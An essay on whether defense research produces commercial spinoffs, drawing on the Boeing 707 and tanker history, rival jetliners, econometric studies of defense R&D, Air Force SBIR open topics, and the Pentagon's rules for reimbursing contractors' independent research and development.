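According to Gholz, Boeing promised the Air Force in 1953 that it would settle any design conflict between the tanker and the airliner in the military's favor. Withey found that Boeing's managers had given employees the same instruction for the prototype. A tanker crew has little use for a wide cabin, and the 707 eventually needed a fuselage 16 inches wider than the prototype's.

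Trying to serve both customers had already slowed Boeing down. Its engineers drew about 150 designs before settling on the final one. Until 1950 they kept returning to variations on the Stratocruiser, partly because they wanted an aircraft that could be both tanker and transport, and partly because Boeing hoped to reuse the Stratocruiser's assembly line and tools. *The Jet Makers* calls this period a false start. Boeing made real progress only when it stopped trying to reuse Stratocruiser parts and started from its jet bombers.

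Defense work also occupied Boeing's staff. In October 1952, as Boeing began building the prototype, 178 of its best shop, planning and inspection staff were in Tucson, Arizona, training the employees of a subcontractor that modified B-47s. Boeing had offered to modify the planes itself, but the Air Force had refused.

In 1955, while Boeing was trying to win its first airline orders, the Strategic Air Command, which wanted the tankers for its bombers, threatened to take delivery of all of them before Boeing sold any airliners. Boeing's salesmen were relying on a promise to deliver earlier than Douglas could, and delivery dates mattered to airlines because an airline with jets could take passengers from one without them. Boeing eventually built tankers and airliners at the same time, but an airline ordering in 1955 could not have been sure that it would.

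Douglas launched its own jet, the DC-8, in June 1955 partly because it believed Boeing was tied up with tankers, according to an *Aviation Week* report cited by AirlineRatings. Later that year, Pan American opened the jet age for American airlines by ordering 20 Boeing 707s and 25 DC-8s. It ordered more of the Douglas jets even though Boeing had a prototype that had been flying for more than a year and Douglas had only a design.

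### Douglas and the DC-8

The DC-8 is the best available check on the popular account because Douglas built it without a tanker order, and it was similar to the 707 and built for the same airlines at about the same time. Douglas was otherwise as much a defense contractor as Boeing's other rivals. Although it delivered almost half of the world's airliners in 1954, 82 percent of its sales were military.

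By the summer of 1961, Douglas had spent $292 million on the DC-8 and sold 172 of them. The company lost $53 million on the program over two years, even after setting its costs against profits from other divisions. Fortune reported in 1957 that Boeing was investing about $185 million in the 707. Every manufacturer's early estimates turned out far too low, and one executive told Time that the companies would "sound like damn fools" if they revealed their first figures. The $107 million difference between the Douglas and Boeing figures is not a sound measure of the tanker's value, because it compares money Douglas had already spent with what Boeing planned to spend.

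The cost of flight testing gives a better idea of how much the tanker saved Boeing. Douglas flew the DC-8 for 2,284 hours of tests at up to $10,000 an hour, which comes to at most $23 million, or 8 percent of the program's cost by 1961. Boeing could have saved only part of such a sum by testing the tanker first, since the 707 still needed its own tests. It would also have saved some of the cost of redesigning faulty parts, which is harder to estimate. Including the shared tooling, the tanker may have saved the 707 program tens of millions of dollars, which is a real subsidy but far less than the cost of the airliner.

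Boeing did not break even on its jetliners until 1964, twelve and a half years after it started. If the Air Force had already paid for the airliner, Boeing should have made money on it much sooner. *The Jet Makers* instead concludes from the date that Boeing badly needed the help. Both readings can be right, because a subsidy that is small compared with the total cost can still decide whether a company survives, especially when its losses run for a decade.

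But Douglas's biggest disadvantage was its late start, and much of the delay was its own choice. Its piston airliners were selling well, with 200 orders in the first half of 1955. It also expected the next step to be the propjet, in which a jet engine turns a propeller. And it had twice done well by letting Boeing go first and then building something better. Donald Douglas, the company's founder, said that "the race is not always to the swiftest nor the first to start." This time Douglas could not improve much on Boeing's design at first, and it had still not recovered the DC-8's development costs when the company failed in 1966.

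Douglas and Lockheed delayed building jetliners partly because they hoped to win the tanker contract and have the government carry some of the risk. Lockheed designed a promising swept-wing jet in 1951 but abandoned it. It instead built a propjet airliner, the Electra, and sold only 188.

### Convair's losses

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, also had plenty of defense business, having built the B-36 and B-58 bombers and the Atlas missile. Gholz puts the loss on its jetliners, the medium-range 880 and the longer-range 990, at about $450 million. Time first put the loss at $425 million, already the largest on a single product in American business history, and raised its figure to $470 million after General Dynamics published its annual report for 1961. By comparison, Ford had lost about $200 million on its Edsel car.

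Convair made several bad decisions that had little to do with defense. To win an order from Howard Hughes, who controlled the airline TWA, it agreed not to sell the 880 to anyone else for a year. Boeing used the time to offer the 720, a smaller version of the 707. Hughes then had some of his half-built 880s put into storage, and finishing them away from the assembly line was very expensive.

Convair tried to recover the money with the 990, which it designed to be faster than any competing jet. It skipped the prototype to save time, so it learned only from the first production aircraft that the 990 could not reach the guaranteed speed, and it had to cut prices and make extensive modifications. Airlines also disliked the 990's five seats across instead of six, and Convair built only 37. According to Time's *General Dynamics' Ordeal*, Convair might have held its losses to about $100 million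 by stopping after the 880.

Military experience did not protect Convair from losses on its airliners. Defense income may even have made the losses worse, because a smaller company without a defense-funded parent would probably have run out of money before it could build the 990.

Still, Convair is weaker evidence against spinoffs than the size of its loss suggests. The B-58 was a small supersonic bomber with a delta wing, and the B-36 was a very large bomber with six piston engines, so neither had much in common with a subsonic jetliner. Convair's failure shows that being a large defense contractor was not enough, but not whether the right military program would have helped.

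### What Boeing gained from its bombers

The best argument against Gholz is that Boeing did have the right military program. The 707's basic layout came from the B-47. Boeing's early designs for that bomber had straight wings, and one resembled the World War II B-29. After American engineers learned of German research on swept wings in 1945, Boeing redesigned the bomber with wings angled back, which reduces drag near the speed of sound. It then adopted another German idea, hanging the engines in pods under the wings. The B-47 flew in December 1947, and the larger B-52 bomber used the same basic layout. *The Jet Makers* describes eight years of intensive work on large jet and propjet aircraft, during which Boeing tried almost every arrangement of engines and wings. The Air Force paid for most of what Boeing learned from building and flying the bombers.

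When the Korean War began, the Air Force wanted B-47s faster than Boeing could make them, so it brought in Douglas and Lockheed as additional manufacturers. Boeing had to give its two competitors drawings and master gauges, teach their engineers its methods, and supply more than 18 complete sets of components. In return, the Air Force raised Boeing's fee on its main B-47 contract from 7.5 to 8 percent of the target cost. Withey thought this was poor compensation, because the B-47 was "clearly a prototype for future commercial airline use" and Boeing had given up the head start that its designer would normally have had.

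Withey probably overstated how much Boeing lost. Competitors could learn how to build a B-47 from drawings and gauges, but not why Boeing had rejected the alternatives or how confident it was that a large jet could make money. By 1954 Boeing expected one 707 to do the work of three Douglas DC-6 piston airliners at only double the operating cost of one DC-6. Lockheed had been building B-47s to Boeing's design for several years, but it predicted that jets would make up only 1 percent of the airliners in service in 1965.

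Gholz's conclusion therefore seems too broad. Experience with large jets probably helped Boeing commit to a jetliner three years before Douglas did. That effect is hard to separate from Allen's judgment, or from Boeing's weak position in piston airliners, which left it with less to lose. Lockheed's abandoned 1951 design also shows that a company could see how to build a jetliner and still decide against it. If military work gave Boeing an edge, it most likely came from what its designers learned from the B-47 and B-52, well before the tanker existed.

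Defense profits are a weaker explanation for Boeing's success, because its rivals also had other business to absorb the cost of their jets. Boeing made $56.7 million on defense work in 1952, nearly as much as its book value at the start of the year, and Withey let it keep all but $13 million, before tax. Without income on that scale, it could hardly have built the prototype or, five years later, put more than its net worth into the 707. According to Time, Boeing covered the development costs of its jets only by writing them off against its profitable divisions. Douglas did the same with the DC-8, and General Dynamics had enough defense business to survive losing more than either company.

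Suppliers' military work helped all the American jetliner makers. Pratt & Whitney had developed the J57 engine for military aircraft, including the B-52, and a civil version powered both the first 707s and the first DC-8s. Convair's 880 used a civil version of the General Electric engine in its B-58. Boeing oversaw about 200 subcontractors and parts makers for the B-47, and it sent managers to teach some of them to work to much tighter tolerances than they were used to. Those firms could then sell better parts to Boeing's competitors. In this way, military spending may well have made all three American jetliners cheaper or better without favoring any of their makers.

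Gholz's comparison cannot measure that benefit, because all three companies had it. A foreign manufacturer would be a better test, and the obvious candidate is De Havilland in Britain, whose Comet was carrying passengers before the Dash 80 flew. The Comet, which had the British government's backing, shows that a company could build a jetliner without an American bomber contract. But a series of crashes grounded it in 1954, so the comparison cannot show how the 707 would have fared against a sound competitor developed without the Air Force's engines or trained suppliers.

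## What studies of many firms show about defense research and commercial success

People remember the 707 and SABRE because they succeeded. Convair's failure is discussed less often, and hardly anyone writes about a military radar that led to no commercial product. To find out what usually happens, economists have compared hundreds or thousands of companies, most of them obscure, using records of which ones received government money and when.

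Studies of many firms address three questions: whether defense research leads companies to do more research of their own, whether it helps the contractor more than its rivals, and whether it produces things that civilians buy. Defense research probably does lead companies to do more research, but that does not answer the other two questions, because a company may be spending its own money only to win the next missile contract.

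### Does defense research displace private research?

Suppose the Pentagon pays an aerospace company to put a hundred engineers on a new missile. If those engineers would otherwise have worked on an airliner at the company's expense, the country gets a missile but no additional research. Economists call this crowding out. The reverse, crowding in, can happen if the contract pays for a laboratory that makes a civilian project cheap enough to attempt, or provides money that no bank would have lent.

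The broadest evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025). The paper uses figures for 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a long-running survey of French companies.

Governments may give research money to industries that are already booming, or to ones in trouble, so simply checking whether private research rises after public research does could be misleading. The economists instead looked for changes in funding that had little to do with how an industry was doing. Defense budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and some industries always get a larger share than others. If aerospace usually gets 40 percent of defense research spending and textiles almost none, an extra $1 billion after an attack should bring aerospace about $400 million and textiles very little. The economists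 used American and French shares to predict each industry's funding in roughly this way, then checked whether private research rose and fell with the predicted funding.

When government funding for an industry's research rose by 10 percent, companies raised their own research spending by about 5 percent the next year. This estimate is rough, since the margin of error that Moretti and colleagues report in a 2020 draft with the same headline result gives a plausible range of about 1 to 9 percent.

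At the average levels of spending in their sample, this works out to $6 of private research for every public dollar. That figure is misleading for defense contractors because the government pays for only a small part of an industry's research in most of the sample, which makes a 5 percent increase in private research large compared with the government's contribution. In the US aerospace industry in 2002, the government paid for $4.3 billion of research and companies for $5.3 billion, so the same percentage effect implies only about 64 cents of private research per public dollar. The French survey, which identifies the companies that received the money, gives 85 cents per euro, though that estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

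Older estimates are lower still. Knott (2025), in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*, describes a 1983 study by Levy and Terleckyj in which each dollar of federal contract research led American companies to spend another 27 cents of their own. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank that favors more federal research, cites an OECD study estimating that each dollar the government gives firms leads to $1.70 of research in total, or 70 cents beyond the government's dollar. For an industry that already gets much of its research money from the government, 25 cents to a dollar of additional research spending per government dollar seems a reasonable guess.

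The main weakness of the newer study is that an attack or a war raises expected weapons sales as well as research budgets. After September 11, aircraft makers might have spent more on research simply because they expected more orders. Moretti and colleagues checked for this using military pay and purchases other than research, which should also rise when the military expands, and found that neither predicted private research. These tests do not completely rule out the problem.

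Higher spending may also buy less additional research than it appears to, because if the number of engineers is fixed in the short run, more money only raises their salaries. In the OECD data, employment of research workers rose more than their pay, which suggests that most of the money paid for additional research. But that result comes from simple correlations, and the estimates based on predicted defense budgets are mostly too imprecise to confirm it.

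The effect on the economy as a whole is small. US defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They did not compare defense research with other public research, so their results do not justify funding defense research for the sake of commercial technology.

### What companies spend their own money on

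US statistics in the 1980s counted all privately funded research as civilian. The economist Frank Lichtenberg thought this was wrong, because the Pentagon often chose contractors by comparing their technical proposals, and companies had to do research to write good ones. *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (Lichtenberg 1986) reports that a typical proposal was between 23,000 and 38,000 pages long. Lockheed spent "in the low hundreds of millions of dollars" before it submitted its proposal for an advanced fighter in February 1986. Official figures would have counted the part of this that Lockheed paid for itself as civilian research.

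Lichtenberg matched federal contract records to the accounts of 187 companies from 1979 to 1984 and compared each company with itself over time. A dollar of sales to the government led to about 10 cents of company-funded research, compared with 2 cents for a dollar of other sales. A dollar of competitively awarded government contracts led to about 42 cents.

Lichtenberg also found signs of crowding out. An extra dollar of research contracts won in competition was correlated with a rise of about 48 cents in a company's own research spending, while an extra dollar awarded without competition was correlated with a fall of about 20 cents. This makes sense if companies spend their own money to win contracts, since a company that is sure of the work has less reason to. When Lichtenberg tried to correct for the possibility that company research also helps win contracts, the results had the same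 signs but were too uncertain to be statistically significant.

He estimated that about 30 percent of private industrial research in 1984 was related to federal purchases, mostly of weapons, as was nearly half of the growth in private research since 1979. He acknowledged that counting all of it as military would somewhat overstate the military share. The sample also consisted mainly of very large companies during a defense buildup, and he had no good data on subcontractors. A version of the study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1988.

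If Lichtenberg is roughly right, a good part of the private research that Moretti and colleagues measured may have been for weapons too. Their productivity result does not exclude this, because an aerospace industry that gets better at building fighters also counts as more productive.

### Whether the contractor gains on its rivals

Industry totals cannot show whether a contractor pulled ahead of its competitors. The French data come closer to showing this because they cover both individual companies and whole industries. The effect on the industry should be larger than the effect on the company if a contract also leads the contractor's rivals to do more research, and smaller if it leads them to do less.

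In the French data, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in all public research funding raised private research by 3.5 percent across an industry but by only 1.2 percent at the company that received the money, which suggests that rivals benefited. For defense funding alone, the increases were 1.5 percent across the industry and 3.7 percent at the company, which suggests that the contractor gained on its rivals. The company estimates are too imprecise to support either conclusion with much confidence.

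Some of the benefit appears to go abroad. In the OECD data, more government-funded research in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries, especially those that patented in similar fields. Company-funded research did not have this effect, and in some comparisons it discouraged foreign competitors. Moretti and colleagues suggest this may be because government-funded research is more basic or comes with a requirement to publish.

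Defense research can also benefit other companies in the same area. During World War II, the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to pay companies and universities for military research. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded to study the places and fields where it had spent heavily. They found that the contracts helped create local clusters of technology companies, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American inventors as a whole also moved toward the fields OSRD had funded, even though wartime orders had kept some of the inventions secret.

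A local cluster gives a contractor access to skilled workers and suppliers, but its start-ups may compete with the company whose engineers founded them. The effect of OSRD's money is also difficult to separate from its choice of contractors, since an office under wartime pressure would pick places that were already good at research. Growth in one town may also come partly from engineers who left another. The study is good evidence that wartime research had lasting effects on where and what Americans invented, but it cannot show how much the original contractors earned from that research.

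### Air Force awards to small companies

The cleanest comparison of winners and losers comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which gives small companies federal money to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally asked for something very specific, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" topics, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

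Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening up military innovation*, compared the two approaches. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many won, so companies just above the cutoff should have been very similar to those just below it. The main sample covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. The economists followed them until January 2023.

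In the accepted manuscript, Howell and colleagues report that winning an open award raised a company's chance of:

- getting a defense contract outside the SBIR program by 11 percentage points, when the average was about 17 percent;
- raising venture capital by about 12 points;
- obtaining a patent by 9 points.

Winning an award on a specified topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it paid about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. It seemed to raise the chance of winning more SBIR awards. Defense officials dislike this result because they want the program to lead to something other than more SBIR awards, and some companies depend on one small award after another.

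About 10 percent of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent for specified topics, so the Air Force may just have found better companies. To check, the economists looked at 507 companies that had applied for specified topics before trying an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a later defense contract by 15 percentage points. Specified topics that drew a wider range of proposals led to more patents, while winning a narrower one appeared to reduce patenting.

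This is fairly strong evidence that the way the government asks for research affects the commercial value of the results. A company that solves the Air Force's exact problem may make something only the Air Force wants. With an open topic, a company can look for a military use for something it is already developing for private customers, and then show investors that a very large buyer is interested.

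But a firm can gain patents and venture capital without selling anything to civilians. Howell and colleagues give the start-up Anduril as an example of a success. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and it then won at least $756 million in military contracts through 2023. Anduril makes military equipment, so its growth is a success for the program but not a spinoff. The study also counted later contracts whether or not they involved the technology that the award paid for.

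The effects are uncertain. Under the most pessimistic assumptions the economists considered, unobserved differences between applicants could explain about half of the advantage of open awards in later contracts and venture capital. The study also provides little evidence about large contractors such as Boeing or IBM, because a $50,000 award can change the prospects of a five-person company much more than theirs.

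### Integrated circuits and the first customer

An open award seems to help a company mainly by leading it to a customer. Government orders also provided a customer, on a far larger scale, for integrated circuits, which put several transistors and their connections on a single chip.

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version better suited to mass production in 1959. Both companies paid for the work themselves. The Air Force was funding a different approach at Westinghouse, called "molecular electronics", which had little commercial success. The Air Force also gave Texas Instruments development money, but only after Kilby had a working device.

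The government's orders mattered more. Early chips cost much more than the separate parts they replaced, so few private customers wanted them. The designers of the Minuteman II missile and of NASA's Apollo guidance computer cared more about weight and reliability than price. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives an average price of $50 per chip in 1962, when military and space programs bought the entire American output. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33, and those programs bought only 37 percent. Manufacturers gained their early experience filling government orders, and private customers then bought the cheaper chips.

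Even so, at least two direct competitors shared the benefit of the orders: Texas Instruments, a major supplier for Minuteman, and Fairchild, a major supplier for Apollo.

Lichtenberg's results for the 1980s fit this history. Federal purchases other than research clearly raised companies' own research spending, while research contracts taken together had no detectable effect. But the two are hard to separate because, as Cioaca (2025) points out, research contracts often carry an implicit promise of later production contracts. A company may accept a research contract mainly for the orders it hopes will follow.

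### *Beyond Spinoff* and the reversed flow

*Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic and four colleagues, argued that the flow of technology from defense to commerce had always been weaker than most people believed and was reversing. One of its main examples was chips, where commercial products were ahead of military ones in many respects by the 1980s.

They objected to the idea that military research produces commercial products automatically and at no extra cost. A company usually has to redesign the product, make it much cheaper and find customers, all of which takes money and skills that a defense contract does not provide. The histories of the 707 and SABRE support this point. Boeing had to widen the fuselage for the airlines, and IBM had to develop new disk storage and terminals.

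Alic and his colleagues also thought the early Cold War had been unusual, because the Pentagon paid for a very large part of American research and foreign competitors were still recovering from World War II. By the late 1980s, private spending had grown much faster, and Japanese companies had become leaders in electronics with almost no military work. Lichtenberg puts the military share of Japan's research at less than 1 percent. Commercial electronics companies brought out new products every year or two, while a weapon could take more than a decade to develop. Special accounting rules, military specifications and secrecy also separated defense divisions from the commercial side of the same company. Alic and his colleagues concluded that the military would increasingly have to adapt commercial technology, and that the government should not count on defense research to keep American industry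 competitive.

Their evidence was mostly case histories and spending totals, so they could not measure how much the flow had weakened. Even if their account of electronics is right, military work may have remained valuable in jet engines, where civilian and military designs have more in common.

Later evidence mostly supports them. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Howell and her colleagues report that the American defense sector has become less innovative relative to the rest of the economy since the early 1990s, a period in which many contractors merged. They rely heavily on patents, which may understate innovation at companies that keep their best ideas secret. But defense officials have reached a similar conclusion. In a 2019 memo quoted in LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021), the Pentagon complained that companies outside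 a "technologically isolated defense industrial base" develop most of the information technology the military needs.

Ashton Carter, one of Alic's coauthors, was able to act on the argument when he became defense secretary in 2015. That year the Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology. The Air Force's open topics were part of the same effort and are closer to spin-on than to spinoff. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year.

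## How the Pentagon pays for research that contractors choose themselves

Large contractors can choose their own research projects without applying to anyone, pay for them, and recover part of the cost through the overhead on their government contracts. The Pentagon calls this independent research and development (IRAD). Small companies, by contrast, have to compete for the chance to propose their own research to the Air Force. The Pentagon repays contractors about $4 billion to $5 billion a year for IRAD, according to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a study by Congress's auditors.

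Independent research and development (IRAD) funding is the defense money that a contractor can most easily put to commercial use. The firm picks the subject, and it also controls the results because the data-rights rules treat the work as privately funded. Even so, most contractors seem to have used IRAD mainly to prepare for their next defense contract.

### From project to repayment

A contractor chooses a project, which can be basic research, applied research, development or a study of a possible new system, but not work that a contract or grant already requires. The firm records the cost of each project and usually spreads the total over all the work of the business unit, like its other overhead.

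Suppose a firm spends $100 million on independent research and development (IRAD) in a year when its other costs are $2 billion: $1.2 billion for cost-type defense contracts, $400 million for fixed-price defense contracts, and $400 million for commercial work. IRAD then adds 5 percent to the cost of all the firm's work. On a cost-type contract with $10 million in other costs, the firm bills the Pentagon another $500,000 for IRAD. Across all its cost-type contracts, which make up 60 percent of its work, it gets back $60 million.

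The firm and a contracting officer normally agree on a forecast of these rates so that the firm can use them in its bids. Within six months of the end of its fiscal year, the firm reports what it actually spent. Auditors may check the figures, and the two sides then negotiate final rates, which can take years if they disagree.

The firm is less certain to recover the remaining $40 million. Of this, $20 million is allocated to fixed-price defense contracts. If the firm and the Pentagon negotiated the prices of those contracts from cost estimates, the prices probably include something for IRAD, but they do not change afterwards. If the firm spends $120 million on IRAD instead of $100 million, it recovers $72 million instead of $60 million through its cost-type contracts, but receives no more from its existing fixed-price contracts. The other $20 million is allocated to commercial work, and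 the firm recovers it only if its commercial customers pay enough.

A firm with only fixed-price or commercial contracts therefore gets little from IRAD, even if it sells a great deal to the Pentagon. It can try to charge a price that covers its research, but it cannot bill the Pentagon for the research itself. In 2025 the Senate proposed a new way for firms to qualify as "nontraditional" contractors, a status that frees them from some purchasing rules. A firm would have qualified if it charged less than $1.1 million a year in IRAD and bidding costs to cost-reimbursement contracts, whatever its total defense sales. Congress dropped the idea from the final bill, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded 'non-traditional' contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

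If IRAD leads to a commercial product, the Pentagon has no claim on the sales, but it can still benefit by repaying less of the firm's research costs. Suppose the product adds $1 billion to the firm's other costs, bringing them to $3 billion, while IRAD stays at $100 million. Cost-type defense contracts then make up 40 percent of the work, so the Pentagon repays $40 million instead of $60 million.

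A contractor can charge the Pentagon for part of the cost of commercial research only if its commercial and defense work share the same overhead. Under the government's accounting standards, a firm has to charge a research project to the parts of the company that caused it or benefit from it. An aerospace company cannot include the cost of research that is only for an airliner in the overhead of its missile division.

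### How the rules loosened

The practice began as a by-product of profit control. *Assessing the Impact of Regulatory and Legislative Changes* (Nunn, Trotta and colleagues, 1997), a study for the Pentagon, traces the program from 1934, when Congress limited profits on naval ships and aircraft to 10 percent of the contract price. Officials then had to decide what counted as a cost, and the Treasury included a reasonable share of "general experimental and development expenses". After World War II, new purchasing rules did not count general research as a cost unless the contract provided for it. Many contractors insisted on being paid for it anyway, and the Air Force agreed but asked them for an annual research plan.

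By the 1980s this had become an elaborate system of control. Officials visited each large contractor's laboratories and scored the technical quality of its projects. Each year they negotiated a ceiling on the IRAD it could charge, taking into account the scores and the projects' military relevance. If the firm in the example had a ceiling of $80 million, it would have recovered 60 percent of that, or $48 million, and nothing for spending above the ceiling. A firm that reported lower spending risked a lower ceiling the next time, so it had a reason to keep spending up to the ceiling.

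Congress removed most of these controls as the Cold War ended. In the defense act for fiscal 1991, it replaced the test of "potential military relevance" with "potential interest" to the department. A law passed in December 1991 listed seven purposes for the Pentagon to encourage. They included military goals, such as better weapons and lower costs, but also U.S. industrial competitiveness, dual-use technologies, and environmental technologies such as pollution control. The same law abolished the technical reviews and the negotiated ceilings. According to *Independent Research and Development (IR&D)* (Gansler and Lucyshyn, 2015), existing ceilings rose by 5 percent a year for three years, and firms could seek full recovery from 1996. Full recovery means the whole share that falls on defense contracts, so the example firm still gets back $60 million of its $100 million from its cost-type work.

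Nunn and colleagues surveyed contractors soon afterwards about how they had used their new freedom. They received 21 responses, including some from 12 of the 15 largest defense contractors or their main divisions. The firms liked the changes. Those that welcomed the end of the military relevance test also tended to report gaining from commercial opportunities, which suggests that some used IRAD to move into civilian markets. One firm reported a "significant diversion" of IRAD to commercial or dual-use work between 1990 and 1994, but it had since turned back to defense.

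However, shrinking defense budgets affected most of the firms more than the new rules did. These firms spent less on IRAD overall and shifted from basic and applied research toward products they could sell soon. Almost half of the firms made more than 80 percent of their sales to the Pentagon, so the obvious products were improvements to weapons it already bought. The survey was small and relied on firms' own accounts, but it gives little support to the fear that contractors would spend defense money mostly on civilian products.

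ATK Thiokol had made a type of solid rocket motor for nearly fifty years when Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan ordered a modified version that was not fully developed. ATK agreed to pay for the development itself, then charged it to the overhead on its American government contracts as independent research and development (IRAD). The government objected that the work was necessary to fill Mitsubishi's order and so could not be "independent". The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, sided with ATK, holding that a contract "requires" research only if the contract explicitly calls for it. In effect, a firm can sell a product to a private customer, leave the development work out of the contract, and have the Pentagon pay part of the cost.

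Gansler and Lucyshyn describe a passage in the defense act for 2011 that appeared to give the Pentagon all the technical data rights from projects paid for with IRAD. An Army lawyer thought the passage might have been a response to the ATK ruling. The next year's act restored the description of IRAD as a private expense.

### The dispute over talking to officials first

The Pentagon had given up control over IRAD in the 1990s, and by 2010 it was complaining that it did not know what it was getting. In November 2016 it adopted a requirement known as the "Kendall Rule", after Frank Kendall, its head of purchasing. The rule applied to major contractors, defined as those that charged more than $11 million a year in IRAD and bidding costs to certain defense contracts. They had to discuss each new project with a knowledgeable defense employee before spending money on it, and record the employee's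 name and the date. The Pentagon would not repay the cost of a project that had not been discussed.

Contractors saw this as the old approval system in a new form. One warned that firms would turn to projects of "perceived interest to identifiable DoD officials". In the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), the Department of Defense replied that these were informal conversations and no one needed permission. The rule's text supported this, but a research manager who needs an official to agree to a meeting will probably choose a project that officials already like. That could discourage commercial research even if no official rejects a proposal.

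The Pentagon then retreated in stages, as Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Reverses Course, Rolls Back IR&D Technical Interchange Rule* (2017) describes. On December 1, 2016, less than a month after adopting the rule, it stopped requiring that the meeting come before the spending. It dropped the meetings altogether in September 2017 and deleted the rule in August 2018. In the repeal notice, published in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2018), the Pentagon explained that a contractor might have a hundred or more projects in a single overhead rate and would have to discuss every one. It estimated that the repeal would save only $1.7 million a year, compared with the more than $4 billion it was repaying. Given such small savings, the contractors who fought the rule so hard were probably more concerned about who would choose the research than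 about the paperwork.

In a related proposal, the Pentagon wanted officials comparing bids for major programs to add the value of any IRAD a bidder planned to use for the work back to its price. Otherwise, a firm could offer a low price for developing a weapon by doing some of the work as IRAD and recovering the cost elsewhere. Inside Government Contracts notes that the American Bar Association's public contract section, an industry council and several law firms all opposed the proposal.

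### The rules after the 2025 and 2026 rewrites

The current statute favors contractors. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to treat IRAD as a "fair and reasonable, and allowable" overhead cost. The Pentagon may not interfere with a contractor's choice of technologies if the firm's chief executive determines that the spending will advance the department's needs for future technology. Congress added the chief executive provision in December 2016, seven weeks after the Kendall Rule appeared, and removed the list of seven purposes in the same law.

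The Pentagon took until January 2023 to put this into its regulations. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) dropped the list, along with the references to industrial competitiveness and dual-use technology. It also ended the official check on whether a project was of "potential interest". The Pentagon had planned to require firms to submit a statement of the chief executive's decision, but dropped the requirement after they objected.

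The new test is narrower on paper than the old one because it refers only to the Pentagon's needs, but the limit on repayment still allows plenty of other research. A firm can charge its defense contracts either their normal share of all its IRAD or the total IRAD that the chief executive has determined will serve the department, whichever is smaller. In the example, defense contracts of both kinds make up 80 percent of the work, so their normal share of the $100 million in IRAD is $80 million. If the chief executive decides that $80 million of the projects serve the Pentagon, the limit has no effect, even if the other $20 million went to purely civilian research. The firm starts to lose reimbursement only if it devotes more than $20 million to such research.

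The recent overhaul of federal purchasing rules barely changed this arrangement. The new government-wide text, reproduced in Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025), still has the section on IRAD. Defense contracting officers have used a revised supplement since February 1, 2026, under the *Class Deviation* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The supplement keeps the chief executive's determination, the limit on repayment, and the requirement that major contractors report their projects to a Pentagon database every year.

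Congress made a larger change for nontraditional contractors, which are, broadly, firms that have not recently worked under the government's full cost accounting standards. The defense act for fiscal 2026 exempts them from several cost rules, including the ones that define allowable costs, as Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) reports. The exemption may cover most defense contractors, but it should have little effect on IRAD payments because the large cost-type contractors that collect most of the money do not qualify.

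Reporting has been less orderly than the rules suggest. In August 2025, the department announced that it would keep 40 of the nearly 200 full-time employees at the Pentagon agency that runs the database, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Makes Cuts, Plans 'AI-First' Transformation For R&D Resource Center*. The reporting portal went offline that November because of security weaknesses and did not return until about April 20, 2026. Nalley (2026), in *Deadline for Submitting IR&D Project Reporting in DTIC is Rapidly Approaching*, describes a Pentagon memo of April 9 that gave contractors until May 31 to enter everything they owed. That left firms about six weeks after the portal returned to enter their projects one at a time. Nalley, a consultant who spent more than 35 years in the Pentagon's audit and contract management agencies, adds that the reports need an executive's certification, even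 though the 2023 rule had removed the requirement to submit one.

### What the money buys

GAO's study is the best available evidence on what contractors do with IRAD. The auditors looked at all 2,242 projects that contractors completed in fiscal 2018 and found that 38 percent matched one of the Pentagon's ten priorities for new technology, such as cybersecurity or quantum science. The other 62 percent were not necessarily commercial. Some served needs that were not on the list, such as the Army's plans for new combat vehicles and long-range missiles. The Pentagon had also set the priorities only that year, when many of the projects must already have been under way.

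The auditors also took a random sample of projects completed between 2014 and 2018. They classed 67 percent as incremental, meaning low-risk work that a firm could quickly put into a product. Another 14 percent were "disruptive", meaning they were more likely to fail but could lead to a breakthrough, and the remaining 19 percent had descriptions too vague to classify. GAO had earlier found that innovative commercial companies put about 20 percent of their research money into disruptive work. Some of the unclassified projects may also have been disruptive, which would narrow the gap between contractors and these companies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the one for contractors is a share of projects rather than money. The cost figures in the Pentagon's database were too unreliable to use.

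Representatives of ten contractors told GAO auditors that they had to meet the Pentagon's existing needs to stay profitable. This fits what Nunn and colleagues had heard more than twenty years earlier, and it helps explain why IRAD does not produce more spinoffs. The Pentagon is the main or only customer for many of these firms. The IRAD products that GAO describes include a Northrop Grumman missile and the semiconductor technology in Raytheon's latest radars.

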